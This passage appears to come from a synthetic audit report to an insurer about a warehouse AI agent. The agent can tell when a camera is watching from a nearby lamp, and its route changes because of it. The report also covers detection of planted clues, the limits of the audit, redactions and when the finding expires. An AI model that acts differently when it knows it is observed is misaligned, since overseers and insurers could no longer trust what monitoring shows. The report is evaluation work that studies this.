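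| Reliability of the methods | They found the planted clue in nine of ten copies and raised no false alarm on the ten without one. With so few copies, the true detection rate could be as low as 61 percent. |
| Limits | The result assumes that the simulated nights resemble real ones. It doesn't cover other aisles, clues that the simulator fails to reproduce, or an agent that resists fine-tuning. |
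| Independence and redactions | The insurer paid a fixed fee. The developer could redact trade secrets but not block publication. It removed one passage, on how it planted the clues, and no conclusion depends on that passage. |
| Expiry | The finding lapses when the developer retrains the agent or anyone changes the wiring, the cameras or the records that the agent can read. |

The insurer can act on this finding without waiting for a proof of ignorance. The footage appears to be a fair sample of the agent's speed, but the agent has a clue about the camera that affects its route. Disconnecting the lamp removes the clue and takes an electrician a few minutes.
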